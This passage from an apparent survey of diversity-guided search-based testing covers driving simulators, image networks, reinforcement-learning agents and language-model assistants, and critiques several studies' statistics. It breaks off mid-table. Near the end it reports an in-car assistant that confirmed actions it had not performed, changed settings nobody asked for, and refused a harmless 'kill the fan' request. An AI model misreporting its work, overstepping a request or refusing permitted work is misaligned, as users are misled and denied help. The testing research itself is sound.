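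6. Update the archive. With a threshold of 0.1, the drive goes in. If its score is among the highest in the current population, its road also becomes a parent for the next cycle.

Without the division in step 4, the quantity with the largest numbers would dominate the distance. If the descriptor paired drift in metres with speed in kilometres per hour, a change of three kilometres per hour would outweigh the difference between a perfect drive and one that left the lane.

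### Loki and the adaptive network

Loki, an early example of this kind of testing, explores the conditions around *adaptive systems*, which monitor themselves and change their own configuration when something goes wrong. Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues introduced it in *Automatically Exploring How Uncertainty Impacts Behavior of Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (2011) because no engineer can list every combination of conditions such a system may meet.

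Ramirez tried Loki on a simulated network of 15 to 30 servers that store copies of the same data. A scenario sets the network's layout and how often servers fail, links break, messages disappear and sensors give false readings. A false reading may cause the network to reconfigure itself to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

Loki's descriptor is a list of scores for how well the network met its requirements, such as copying every item to every server and staying within budget. The distance between two runs is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. If two runs score (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8, 0.9) on three requirements, they are 0.4 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.9 apart. The search ran for 15 generations of 20 scenarios, compared each run with its ten nearest neighbours, and archived the top fifth of each generation.

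Ramirez compared Loki with random search 25 times, giving each method a budget of 300 scenarios. Loki's median novelty score was 96.4, compared with 28.1 for random search. Loki selects for novelty and random search doesn't, so the gap shows that Loki works as designed, but it doesn't show that Loki finds more faults. On average, 143 of random search's 300 scenarios caused the system to break a requirement, apparently more than with Loki. Most of the random search runs resembled one another, but Ramirez did not count the distinct kinds of failure that each method found.

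Nearly half of all random scenarios failed, so testers could find failures without help. Loki's contribution was to pick out a small, varied set for an engineer to study. In one scenario, a server that had lost its connection to the rest of the network received a new item and then failed, permanently losing the item.

About 62% of Loki's most novel scenarios violated the requirement to keep data available. The others met it, but some did so in ways an engineer wouldn't want. In several of these, the network kept reconfiguring itself to mend broken connections, and each repair put working servers on hold. The data arrived about 24 time steps late in a 300-step simulation. An oracle that checked only for violated requirements would have passed these runs.

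### Enki and the raindrop

Langford and Cheng (Cheng had also worked on Loki) applied the idea to neural networks that interpret images. Their tool, Enki, searches for conditions missing from a network's training data, such as a raindrop on the camera lens. The raindrop has four settings: horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur.

Enki adds the same raindrop to every image in a sample. Its descriptor of the network's behaviour combines the network's performance on each class of object, the share of its neurons that respond, and which ones do. Enki compares each raindrop with its three nearest neighbours in an archive of 50. When the archive is full, Enki drops the entries that add least to its diversity.

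After 30 generations, the archive consisted mainly of large raindrops near the centre of the image. They looked similar but affected the network in different ways. A search for different-looking raindrops would have scattered them across the lens, including in places where they have little effect.

Langford and Cheng compared Enki with random conditions and with DeepTest, a tool that searches for images that activate more of a network's neurons. They used two networks. One named the object in a small picture, with 91% accuracy on unaltered images. The other located objects in street scenes and found 88% of them. The table shows how many percentage points worse, on average, each network did under Enki's conditions than under those from the other two methods.

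| Condition | Naming objects: Enki vs random | Naming objects: Enki vs DeepTest | Finding objects: Enki vs random | Finding objects: Enki vs DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| All three | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Enki found harder conditions in every case, even though it did not search for failures. Most random conditions barely affected the networks. The descriptor led the search for different results towards errors, because a network can get every class right in only one way but can get classes wrong in many combinations.

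The largest gaps probably overstate the number of real faults. Brightness could fall to zero, which turns the image black, and zero contrast turns it uniformly grey, so no network could name the object. A large raindrop can also hide the object completely, and Langford and Cheng advise leaving such images out of retraining. A tester also needs to check that the object is visible before counting a wrong answer as a failure.

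The experiment also shows the danger of using neuron activity as a substitute for code coverage. When Langford and Cheng varied brightness or contrast, harder conditions tended to activate fewer neurons, so a search for more activity would have moved away from the failures. With raindrops, they found no strong relationship. Enki avoids the problem because it rewards both unusually low and unusually high activity.

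They then trained new copies of the networks with half the images altered to match Enki's archive. To measure robustness, they compared the network's output on an image $x$ with its output on altered versions of that image:

$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{\delta} D_{KL}\big(P(x),\,P(x+\delta)\big)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the possible answers, $\delta$ is one of the alterations, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two such lists are. If the most disruptive raindrop shifts the output by 0.5 on this measure, the robustness is 2. If retraining halves that shift, the robustness doubles to 4.

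Retraining the object-naming network with Enki's conditions raised its robustness by 2.67 to 4.99, depending on the condition. This was 0.45 to 1.68 more than retraining with random conditions achieved, a statistically significant difference. Random conditions therefore delivered 66% to 83% of the improvement, so a tester can get most of the benefit by adding varied weather of any kind.

Langford also used Enki on the throttle controller of a simulated vehicle, modelled on a real one-fifth-scale vehicle. Enki looked for patterns of speed commands that made the controller respond differently, and an optimiser then tuned the controller on them. In preliminary experiments, the tuned controller followed varied commands with less error.

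### Evolving another driver

Loki and Enki describe a test by a fixed list of settings. Zilberman, Chan and Cheng (2026), in *EvoDriver*, instead evolve a small program that drives another vehicle near the car under test. The program is a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions, so the vehicle can respond to what the car does, unlike one that follows a fixed path. For example, it might brake if the car under test is close behind and change lanes otherwise.

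EvoDriver evolves these programs by genetic programming, which alters and recombines pieces of code, and rewards those that make the car under test respond in new ways. A driver that moves slightly towards that car's lane may score highly if the car reacts in a new way, while one that swerves wildly two lanes away earns nothing if the car carries on as before.

Demonstrations of EvoDriver include a merging lane and a junction where the roads meet at an angle. Zilberman and colleagues report undesirable behaviour and edge cases that other tests might miss, but the published summary and demonstrations give no failure counts or comparison with random search. Without results for randomly built drivers, the natural baseline, there is no way to tell how much of the success comes from novelty and how much from putting an unpredictable driver on the road. A freely evolved driver can also cause collisions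 that no car could avoid, so the oracle must account for who was at fault.

### Varied roads or a varied set of roads

Fierbeck counted failures, and novelty search found the fewest. The thesis compares novelty search, which looked for a set of roads that differed from one another, with a multi-objective search, which looked for roads that each contained a lot of variety.

Both searches described a road by the same two numbers, a curve value and a speed value. Fierbeck divided bends into 12 kinds by direction (left or right), length (short or long) and sharpness (sharp, medium or wide). The curve value is the share of these 12 kinds that a road contains. The speed value is the share of 12 speed bands covered by a car's average speeds on the road's different sections. A road with seven kinds of bend and five speed bands therefore has the values (0.58, 0.42).

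Novelty search was designed to spread its roads as far apart as possible on these two numbers, so monotonous roads were worth keeping alongside varied ones. The multi-objective search discarded monotonous roads because it selected for high values of both numbers.

Fierbeck's third method, which the thesis calls random, generated sets of roads at random, ran the simulator's built-in driver on them, and kept the set on which that driver left the road most often. It therefore selected for failures, though of a different driver from the one under test. The thesis has no baseline that uses random roads without this selection.

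Each method ran 15 times for six hours, and each run produced a set of ten roads. DeepDriving, which combines a neural network with hand-written control rules, then drove them all. It left the road an average of 29 times per set of ten roads with the multi-objective search, 24 times with the selected random roads and 14 times with novelty search. The roads from the first two methods got harder over the six hours, but those from novelty search did not.

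About 64% of the roads from novelty search scored below 0.7 on at least one of the two numbers, compared with 15% from the multi-objective search. DeepDriving drove off these less varied roads less often. The failures from novelty search weren't more diverse either, as the car left the road on much the same kinds of bend with both methods. Short, wide right-hand bends accounted for 22% of the failures with novelty search and 24% with the multi-objective search.

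The result counts against this version of novelty search more than against the method in general. DeepDriving drove the roads only after the search had finished, and the speed values came from the simulator's built-in driver. The search therefore compared roads, much as adaptive random testing compares inputs, and had no information about what the system under test did. The thesis also tested only one driving system. Still, it suggests that when a simulator is slow, each run should include many different situations.

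### How a descriptor hides a fault

Fierbeck's two numbers can be the same for very different drives. Suppose road A has four kinds of left-hand bend and road B has four kinds of right-hand bend. If the car uses six speed bands on each, both roads are at (0.33, 0.50), so the distance between them is zero.

Suppose the car under test has a fault that makes it run wide on right-hand bends. The table gives invented results for these two roads and for two drives along a gentle road, one of them under the shadow of a bridge. The car fails if it drifts more than two metres.

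| Drive | Largest drift to the left | Largest drift to the right | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left-hand bends | 0.1 m | 0.6 m | 2 m/s² |
| B, right-hand bends | 1.4 m | 0.1 m | 2 m/s² |
| C, gentle road | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 1 m/s² |
| D, gentle road with a shadow | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 5 m/s² |

If drive A is already in the archive, a search that uses Fierbeck's descriptor treats drive B as a repeat. It will probably discard road B, even though the car came within 0.6 metres of failing there and a slightly tighter bend might have sent it out of the lane.

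A descriptor made of the two drifts puts A and B 1.39 metres apart, so the search keeps B and can go on to tighten its bends. The same descriptor puts C and D at the same point, even though the car braked hard for a shadow in one of them. The search discards that drive as a repeat, so it can't go on to darken the shadow, which might have made the car stop in fast traffic.

Adding the braking figure separates C from D, but the descriptor still doesn't distinguish a car that drifts once from one that weaves throughout the drive. Each extra number also makes the behaviour space larger and harder to cover. The oracle checks every run regardless of the descriptor, so the search may still find a failure that the descriptor ignores, but only by chance, because it can't use near misses to work towards that failure.

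### Feature maps

To set up the grid for feature-map search, the tester chooses a few features and divides each into bands. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites:

1. Run some random candidates and place each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the best goal score.
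2. Choose a filled cell at random and mutate the candidate in it.
3. Run the mutant and find its cell.
4. If the cell is empty or the mutant beats the candidate already there, put the mutant in. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

In a driving test, the features could be the number of bends and the tightness of the sharpest one, and the goal could be to bring the car as close as possible to the edge of its lane. Suppose the best road so far with three moderate bends brings the car within 0.7 metres of the edge. A mutant in the same cell that brings the car within 0.4 metres replaces that road. Another mutant has five bends and never brings the car closer than 1.8 metres, but the search still keeps it if no earlier road had that combination of features.

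MAP-Elites uses a goal score only to choose between candidates in the same cell. AFL does something similar when it records the fastest and shortest input for each edge. MAP-Elites also chooses cells at random, so every filled cell has the same chance of producing offspring, whereas Lehman and Stanley's search favours candidates in sparse regions.

Searching one cell can improve the candidates in another, because mutating a road from one cell often produces a road that belongs in a different one. This is the same stepping-stone argument as before, except that candidates within each cell are now compared by a goal score. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching for all the cells together produced better candidates in each cell than a separate search for each one.

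A cell can stay empty because no possible candidate has that combination of features, or because the search failed to find one. The map doesn't show which, so a tester shouldn't count an empty cell as a pass. A full cell can also hide a failure. If the car leaves the lane to the left on one road and to the right on another, and both roads belong in the same cell, the map keeps only one of them.

### DeepHyperion's maps of digits and roads

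DeepHyperion applies MAP-Elites to systems that use neural networks, scoring each test by how close the system came to failing. Zohdinasab and colleagues tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits and on one that steers a simulated car.

For digits, the score is the network's confidence in the correct answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. If it gives a picture of a 5 a confidence of 0.55 for 5 and 0.40 for 6, the score is 0.15. If a mutant changes these to 0.45 and 0.48, the score is −0.03 and the network has misread the digit. For driving, the score is the smallest value during the drive of

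$$\frac{w}{2} - d$$

where $w$ is the width of the lane and $d$ is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the lane. In a four-metre lane, a car that drifts 1.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that drifts 2.3 metres scores −0.3. DeepHyperion looks for the lowest scores in both cases.

DeepHyperion represents each digit as a set of smooth curves and moves their control points, so a slightly altered 5 still looks like handwriting. Changing individual pixels could turn the digit into something nobody would write. DeepHyperion alters roads in the same way, using a road model similar to that of DeepJanus, an earlier tool that rewards both novelty and closeness to failure.

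Zohdinasab and colleagues also propose a way to choose the features. People look at existing digits or roads, along with what the system did on them, and label the properties that seem important. The researchers then look for a formula that matches each label. For digits, a measure of how broken up the digit looks had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, and a measure of boldness reached 0.67. Their formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05, which was not significant, so a map based on it would have an axis labelled "smoothness" that didn't measure what people meant. The three road measures had correlations between 0.58 and 0.66.

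The number of cells should suit the time available. DeepHyperion multiplies each feature by a constant and rounds down, so with a constant of 100, a boldness of 0.437 goes in band 43. Two features with 100 bands each make 10,000 cells. A digit network can classify that many images quickly, but if each simulated drive takes two minutes, one drive per cell would take about two weeks. A 25 by 25 grid would take about 21 hours.

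Zohdinasab and colleagues report that DeepHyperion explored the feature space widely, while existing test generators missed parts of it and found failures only in a narrow region. Their main comparison is with other generators, not random search. They also measure success by how widely failures are spread over a feature map, which DeepHyperion is designed to fill and tools with other aims are not. That measure is fair if the features matter to the tester, but it doesn't show that DeepHyperion finds more faults of every kind.

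The map's edges also affect such comparisons. DeepHyperion compares tools on a common grid that spans the lowest to the highest feature values any of them reached. If every tool missed the roads with very tight bends, those roads fall outside the grid, and missing them doesn't count against any tool.

DeepHyperion chooses parents at random, so it uses as many runs on unproductive cells as on productive ones. A 2022 successor, DeepHyperion-CS, considers how much earlier candidates have contributed to the search. Zohdinasab and co-workers report that it found significantly more failures with five of the six feature combinations tested, and was up to 65% more efficient than DeepHyperion. It also filled up to 200% more cells than the tested systems' training data, so its tests could add kinds of example that the data lacked.

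Feature maps have since been used to judge other tools. The organisers of a contest for generators of driving tests used them to measure how varied the failures were, as *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) explains. The maps used features of both the roads and the driving, so a tool gained little from producing the same failure on dozens of similar roads.

### Maps for agents that learn from reward

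The same approach suits *reinforcement-learning* agents, which learn by trial and error what actions earn a reward. The system under test is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A test can be a starting situation. For a simulated walking robot, the features might be how far it walked and how much it swayed, and the goal of the search might be a low reward. A run in which the robot topples immediately and one in which it staggers forty metres before falling would then fill different cells, though each would add one to a simple failure count.

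In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues look for such differences using *quality diversity* algorithms, the family that includes MAP-Elites. They argue that testing should reveal failures that are diverse as well as numerous, and they adapt the algorithms to policy testing.

Randomness can cause errors in a feature map, because the map gives each test one score and one cell. If the ground or the robot's own actions vary randomly, the same start can lead to a fall on one run and a steady walk on the next. One unlucky run could then put a harmless test in the map as a failure, and it would stay there because ordinary tests in the same cell could not beat its score. Repeating every test reduces the error, but a tester who runs each test ten times can try only a tenth as many starts.

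Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) address the same lack of variety without a grid. They start from INDAGO, a tool designed to produce as many failures as possible, and point out that many failures may include only a few types of error. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, searches for scenarios that are both likely to fail and different from one another, and picks from those with the best trade-offs between the two. They evaluated it on three reinforcement-learning agents, one of them a simulated humanoid.

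## Rewarding novelty and failure together

INDAGO-Nexus is one of several tools that reward both novelty and closeness to failure. The simplest way is to add the two scores together, but the tester then has to decide how much novelty should count the same as coming one metre closer to failure, and a poor choice lets one score dominate the other. *Pareto-based search* avoids this decision by keeping the scores separate.

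### Searching with two scores

One test *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose a car has to stop for a pedestrian. A test is more useful to the tester if the car gets closer to the pedestrian, and also if the car is moving faster when it is closest.

| Test | Smallest gap | Speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| B | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
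| C | 1.2 m | 1.5 m/s |
| D | 2.0 m | 2.5 m/s |

B dominates C because it has both a smaller gap and a higher speed. None of A, B and D dominates another, because in any pair, each test is better on one score. These three make up the *Pareto front*, the set of tests that no other test dominates.

The usual algorithm for finding the front is NSGA-II, which dates from 2002. *TESTNAV* (2026), which uses it to test robustness, describes its main steps:

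1. Run a random population of tests and calculate their scores.
2. Choose parents from the better tests, then recombine and mutate them to make new tests.
3. Run the new tests and pool them with the old population.
4. Sort the pool into fronts. The tests that nothing dominates form the first front. Without those, the tests that nothing else dominates form the second, and so on.
5. Fill the next population one front at a time. If a front has more tests than there are places left, keep those whose scores lie farthest from their neighbours' scores. Return to step 2.

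With three places to fill, the search in the example would keep A, B and D. With two, it would keep A and D, because the algorithm gives priority to the ends of a front.

Step 5 spreads the population out only by score. Two drives might both pass the pedestrian at a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 2 metres per second, one because of heavy rain and the other because a parked van blocked the view. NSGA-II treats them as near-copies and may drop one, although they could reveal different faults.

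### What DeepJanus adds

DeepJanus, which Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella introduced in 2020, combines NSGA-II with novelty search. It looks for the border between correct and incorrect behaviour, so each candidate is a pair of similar inputs. If the inputs are roads, for example, the car ideally stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) describes one objective that rewards a pair for being close to the border and a second that rewards it for differing from existing pairs while its two members stay similar.

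Later tools have borrowed two parts of this design. The first is an archive with an entry threshold, like Lehman and Stanley's. The second is the use of each test's distance from the nearest archived test as another score to maximise.

The extra score changes which tests survive. Suppose the archive holds several tests much like B and none like C. B still beats C on gap and speed, but C beats B on distance, so B no longer dominates C and the search can keep both. However, tests dominate one another less often as the number of scores grows, so the search selects less strongly for dangerous ones.

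The search also borrows *repopulation*, which replaces some of the most dominated tests with freshly generated ones in every generation. Distance from the archive can only help the search choose among the tests it has, and mutants usually resemble their parents. A fresh test can land in a part of the input space that no existing family of tests has reached.

Like adaptive random testing, DeepJanus measures distance between inputs, using edit distance for roads and pixel differences for images.

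The threshold depends on the system and the distance measure, so testers usually set it by experiment. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), for example, compared thresholds by how many cells of a feature map the search covered, and chose 4.5.

### Measuring how much of a failure region a search finds

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, asked whether these additions help a search find failures throughout a failure region instead of in only one part of it. They needed to know where the failures were, so they chose systems small enough to map.

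One was an industrial valet-parking system from Bosch, which drives a car to a free parking space. In the test scenario, a pedestrian hidden behind an object walks into the car's path. Each test sets the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second) and when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 5 seconds). The search used separate scores for how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was moving at the time. The distance score gave extra weight to pedestrians in front of the car.

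The other system was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The search made small changes to 20 pictures of a 5, aiming to lower both the brightness of the pen strokes and the network's confidence in the right answer.

Sorokin and colleagues gave each system three oracles of increasing strictness. The most lenient parking oracle counted a test as a failure if the car came too close while moving faster than 1 metre per second. The two stricter ones required the car to come closer and move faster than 2 metres per second. For the digits, the network's confidence in a wrong answer had to exceed its confidence in the right one by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95.

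They then mapped the parking failures by testing every combination of 25 values for each input, which took 15,625 runs and either 43 or 87 hours (the paper gives both figures). Of these runs, 558 failed under the lenient oracle, 90 under the medium one and 62 under the strict one. A grid of 1,000 altered digits contained between 181 and 266 failures, depending on the oracle.

With these failures as a reference, they could calculate the *Coverage Inverted Distance*, or CID, which is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest failure the search found:

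$$\text{CID}(A,Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\min_{a \in A}\lVert z-a\rVert$$

Here $Z$ is the set of known failures, $|Z|$ is how many there are, and $A$ is the set of failures the search found. Lower values are better.

Suppose that tests have a single input and the known failures are at 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. One search finds three failures, at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The distances from the known failures to the nearest of these are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.6, so the search's CID is their average, 0.275. Another search finds two failures, at 0.25 and 0.85. Every known failure is 0.05 from the nearer of these, so this search's CID is 0.05.

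CID gives an advantage to searches that find many failures, because an extra failure can reduce a search's distance to a known failure but can never increase it. Sorokin and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe CID as independent of how many failures a search finds.

### Random search covered more

Ordinary NSGA-II, a goal-guided search, had that advantage but still did worse than random search. Sorokin and colleagues also ran a diversified version with an archive and repopulation, both modelled on DeepJanus. They allowed each search 2,000 runs of the parking system or 1,000 of the digit network, and repeated it ten times. The table gives the average CID for the parking system.

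| Oracle | Share of grid failing | Goal-guided search | Diversified search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.171 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.272 |

Diversification narrowed the gap between goal-guided and random search by 60.6% for the parking system and 43.7% for the digits, an average of 52.1%. Under the lenient parking oracle, the gap fell from 0.158 to 0.080.

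But diversified search never beat random search. Random search was significantly better with all three digit oracles and the lenient parking oracle, and the difference was not significant with the other two parking oracles. The three methods ranked in the same order on the parking system when the researchers used coarser grids, or reference points chosen to be far apart. OMOPSO, a different Pareto-based algorithm that moves a swarm of candidates through the input space, did no better than random search either.

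The number of failures gives the opposite ranking. In one run with the lenient parking oracle, goal-guided search found 429 failures, diversified search 137 and random search 89. With the strict oracle, the numbers were 111, 69 and 10. Goal-guided search had found a few dangerous combinations and kept returning to them.

Goal-guided search also found its first failure in the parking system sooner, after an average of 1.5 to 4.5 iterations, compared with 5 to 10 for random search. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of goal-guided search. If an iteration is a generation of 40 tests, random search should find a lenient failure in the first iteration about three times in four, because 3.6% of tests fail. An average of five or more iterations is hard to reconcile with that rate.

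Goal-guided search is therefore the better choice for a tester who only needs to know whether the parking system can fail. A tester who also wants to know the conditions under which it fails needs failures from across the region. If the search only finds failures with the car near its top speed, a speed limit may look like a sufficient fix, even though the car may also fail at lower speeds when the pedestrian starts late.

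CID doesn't measure how many faults a search has found, though. All 558 lenient failures could come from a single weakness, such as braking too late for a hidden pedestrian, and two neighbouring failures could have different causes. Sorokin and colleagues don't study root causes, but they argue that widely spread failures make those causes easier to identify.

### How far the argument from dimensions holds

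Sorokin and colleagues argue that Pareto-based search should cover failures poorly in any system. If a tester plots gap against speed, the failing tests fill an area of the graph, and the Pareto front is a line along the edge of that area. Even a search that found the whole front would leave almost all of the area unexplored.

The same applies to the inputs. With three inputs, the failures fill a volume, while the tests on the front lie on a surface or a curve inside it. In general, if the set of failures has $n$ dimensions, the set of tests on the front has at most $n-1$.

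This describes where the search ends up, but the experiment's 429 failures include every failure found along the way, not just those on the final front. Any finite set of tests is also a set of points with no volume, whether a random or a goal-guided search produced it, so coverage depends on how well the points are spread. The argument explains why goal-guided search tends to produce clusters, but it doesn't prove that the failures found this way must cover the region badly.

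It is weaker still when distance from the archive is one of the scores. A test's gap and speed stay the same throughout the search, but its distance from the archive shrinks as the search stores similar tests. The front therefore moves, so over the course of the search it can cover an area rather than a single line. The same feedback pushes novelty search towards even coverage.

The argument therefore can't explain why diversified search failed to beat random search. One likely reason is that two of diversified search's three scores still rewarded the same dangerous tests, and it had only 50 generations to move away from them.

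The experiment also can't show whether the archive or repopulation narrowed the gap, because the researchers added both at once. Repopulation makes goal-guided search more like random search, and replacing the whole population in every generation would make it random search. Since random search was the baseline, some of the improvement may have come from becoming more like it.

A large input space makes failure regions harder to cover with either method. With two scores, the best tests typically lie along a curve regardless of the number of inputs, and a curve covers ten dimensions even more poorly than three. Random search covers a failure region only if it hits that region often enough. In 2,000 runs of the parking system, it should find about 71 failures with the lenient oracle but only eight with the strict one. Its lead over diversified search was clear in the first case but not significant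 in the second. If one test in a million failed, 2,000 random tests would almost certainly find no failures.

Directed search must therefore outperform random search once failures are rare enough, but the failures in this study weren't that rare. Even under the strict parking oracle, one run in 250 failed, and at least 18% of the altered digits failed. CID makes rarer failures hard to study because the tester first has to find them by brute force. Trying 25 values for each of ten inputs would take about 95 trillion runs. Sorokin and colleagues suggest fast approximations of the system, or mathematical test functions whose failure regions are easy to calculate.

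### Diversified tests for language models

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) applied diversified search to systems that answer requests in ordinary language and have far more possible inputs. In one task, they tested whether a language model gives unsafe answers. In another, they tested assistants that recommend places to drivers, and in a third, assistants that operate a car's lights, windows and heating. For each of the two driving tasks, they tested an open-source assistant and an industrial one from BMW.

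The search mutates a list of features, because direct changes to the text would mostly produce nonsense. For a navigation request, these features include the type of place, the cuisine, the minimum rating, the politeness of the wording, and disturbances such as missing words or an added "uh". There are about 11.7 million combinations for navigation and 1.87 billion for car controls.

To run a test, the method gives the chosen features to a language model, which writes a request, such as a polite one for an Italian bar with a rating of 4. The method sends the request to the assistant and scores the reply. In the navigation task, the reply gets two scores from 0 to 1, one from another language model for how well it is worded and one for how well the recommended place matches the request. The test fails if either score is below 0.75.

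Diversified search adds a third score, the distance from the request to the nearest one in an archive of earlier failures. It measures this distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. It also replaces weak tests, using one of two versions of repopulation. The simpler version uses random tests as replacements. Greedy repopulation draws several random candidates for each place and keeps the one farthest from the archive, as adaptive random testing does.

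The study covered 18 configurations, each pairing one of the tasks with a particular system and language model. Each method had six runs of two hours per configuration, or about 900 tests per run. These are the average numbers of failures for two of the configurations:

| Configuration | Goal-guided search | Diversified, simple repopulation | Diversified, greedy repopulation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
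| Safety, GPT-4o | 216 | 96 | 114 | 77 |
| Open-source navigation, GPT-5 | 209 | 128 | 116 | 56 |

Diversified search found fewer failures than goal-guided search but more than random search in both cases. Its advantage over random search did not hold for every system. With GPT-5, BMW's car-control assistant failed an average of 31 times under diversified search with simple repopulation and 32 times under random search.

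Not all of these are real failures, because the judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, makes mistakes. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed failures and false alarms, were 0.79 for safety, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car controls, where 1 is perfect. A search guided by the judge's score may also learn to produce replies that the judge misclassifies, which would inflate its failure count more than random search's.

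#### A mistaken claim about significance

On the safety task with GPT-4o, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues found 216 ± 17 failures using goal-guided search and 96 ± 9 using diversified search with simple repopulation. These results contradict their claim that there was no statistically relevant difference between goal-guided and diversified search in the number of failures found on that task.

If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, each method's six runs must all lie within about 2.2 standard deviations of their average. The worst goal-guided run would then have found at least about 178 failures, and the best diversified run at most about 117. The study compares methods with a rank-based test, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 when two groups of six don't overlap.

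The same calculation separates the two methods on DeepSeek-V2-16B, where they averaged 412 and 230 failures. The difference may well be insignificant for some of the other models, such as Gemma4-E4B (99 and 77). But the study's closing statement that the two kinds of search detect failures at comparable rates is too favourable to diversified search. The abstract's statement that diversified search detects fewer failures is more accurate.

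#### Variety in equal-sized samples

To measure failure diversity, the researchers pooled the failures from every method and clustered them using embeddings of both the request and the reply. A method that finds more failures tends to reach more clusters, so they compared samples of equal size. For each configuration, they took the number of failures found by the least successful method, drew that many at random from each method's failures, and counted the clusters represented. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the counts.

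| Share of clusters covered | Goal-guided search | Diversified, simple repopulation | Diversified, greedy repopulation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50% | 60% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car controls, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

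Diversification raised average coverage from 72% to 77% or 78%, which only matched random search. Random search did best on safety and the open-source car controls, while diversified search did best on both navigation systems. The two BMW systems are little help in comparing the methods, because every method covered at least 94% of their clusters.

Equal-sized samples measure the variety per failure, not the variety in a whole run. Suppose a system has ten kinds of failure. Goal-guided search finds 200 failures, 155 of one kind and five of each of the other nine. Random search finds 20 failures, two of each kind. Both searches find all ten kinds, but a sample of 20 goal-guided failures contains only 4.7 kinds on average, so the comparison gives goal-guided search 47% and random search 100%.

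Variety per failure matters when a person has to read the failures and has time for only a few. If a tester can sort hundreds of failures automatically, the total number of kinds of failure matters more. The published tables give coverage only for equal-sized samples, so they don't show which method reaches the most clusters in two hours. With GPT-4o on the safety task, goal-guided search found nearly three times as many failures as random search, so it may have reached more clusters in total.

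For the same reason, the 78% tie probably understates what diversified search achieves. If two methods have the same variety per failure but one finds twice as many failures, it will usually find more kinds of failure.

The clusters are also only a rough guide to the number of faults. For BMW's car-control assistant with GPT-5, a company expert read 20 tests from each cluster and recommended merging related clusters, which left six types of failure. The most common type was carrying out only part of a request. The assistant also changed settings nobody had mentioned, confirmed actions it had not performed, and refused to "kill the fan", probably because it mistook the slang for a harmful request.

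Embeddings may separate failures that the expert would group together. An assistant that ignores half of a request about windows makes the same kind of mistake when it ignores half of a request about seat heating, but the texts are about different things. Diversified search is rewarded for distance between embeddings of the requests, so measuring variety with embeddings should favor it, but random search matched it on this measure.

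### Why studies disagree about random search

Some studies find that directed search produces more diverse failures than random search, even without a reward for novelty. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021) tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulation of a pedestrian crossing the road. Their genetic algorithm used a single score that combined the car's distance from other road users, the length of its journey and the number of collisions. The search was limited to 200 runs of about ten seconds each.

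The genetic algorithm found about twice as many collisions as random search. Its failing tests were also farther apart: the average distance between them ranged from 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random search. However, many of the collisions did not recur when the researchers reran the same test, so a failing test's settings may have had little to do with its failure.

Average distance and CID can also rank the same searches in opposite orders. Suppose each test has one input and the known failures are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Two searches each find four failures.

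| Failures found at | Average distance between them (higher is better) | CID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The search that found only the two extremes, each twice, is more diverse by average distance than the one that covered the whole range, but less diverse by CID. A genetic algorithm that pushes its settings to the ends of their allowed ranges could therefore look very diverse by average distance, and Ebadi and colleagues don't report whether theirs pushed its settings this way.

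Other measures depend heavily on the number of failures. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) ranked six generators of driving tests by the share of cells their failures reached on a feature map. The map divided each of four features into ten bands, and the resulting 10,000 cells made the grid so fine that the score was almost a count of failures.

This is easiest to see for Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. The table gives the average number of failures and the coverage score for four of the tools. The columns for the two driving systems appear to be swapped in the published ranking, so the table uses the corrected order.

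| Tool | Failures per run | Coverage score | Failures divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 6.0 | 0.085 | 71 |
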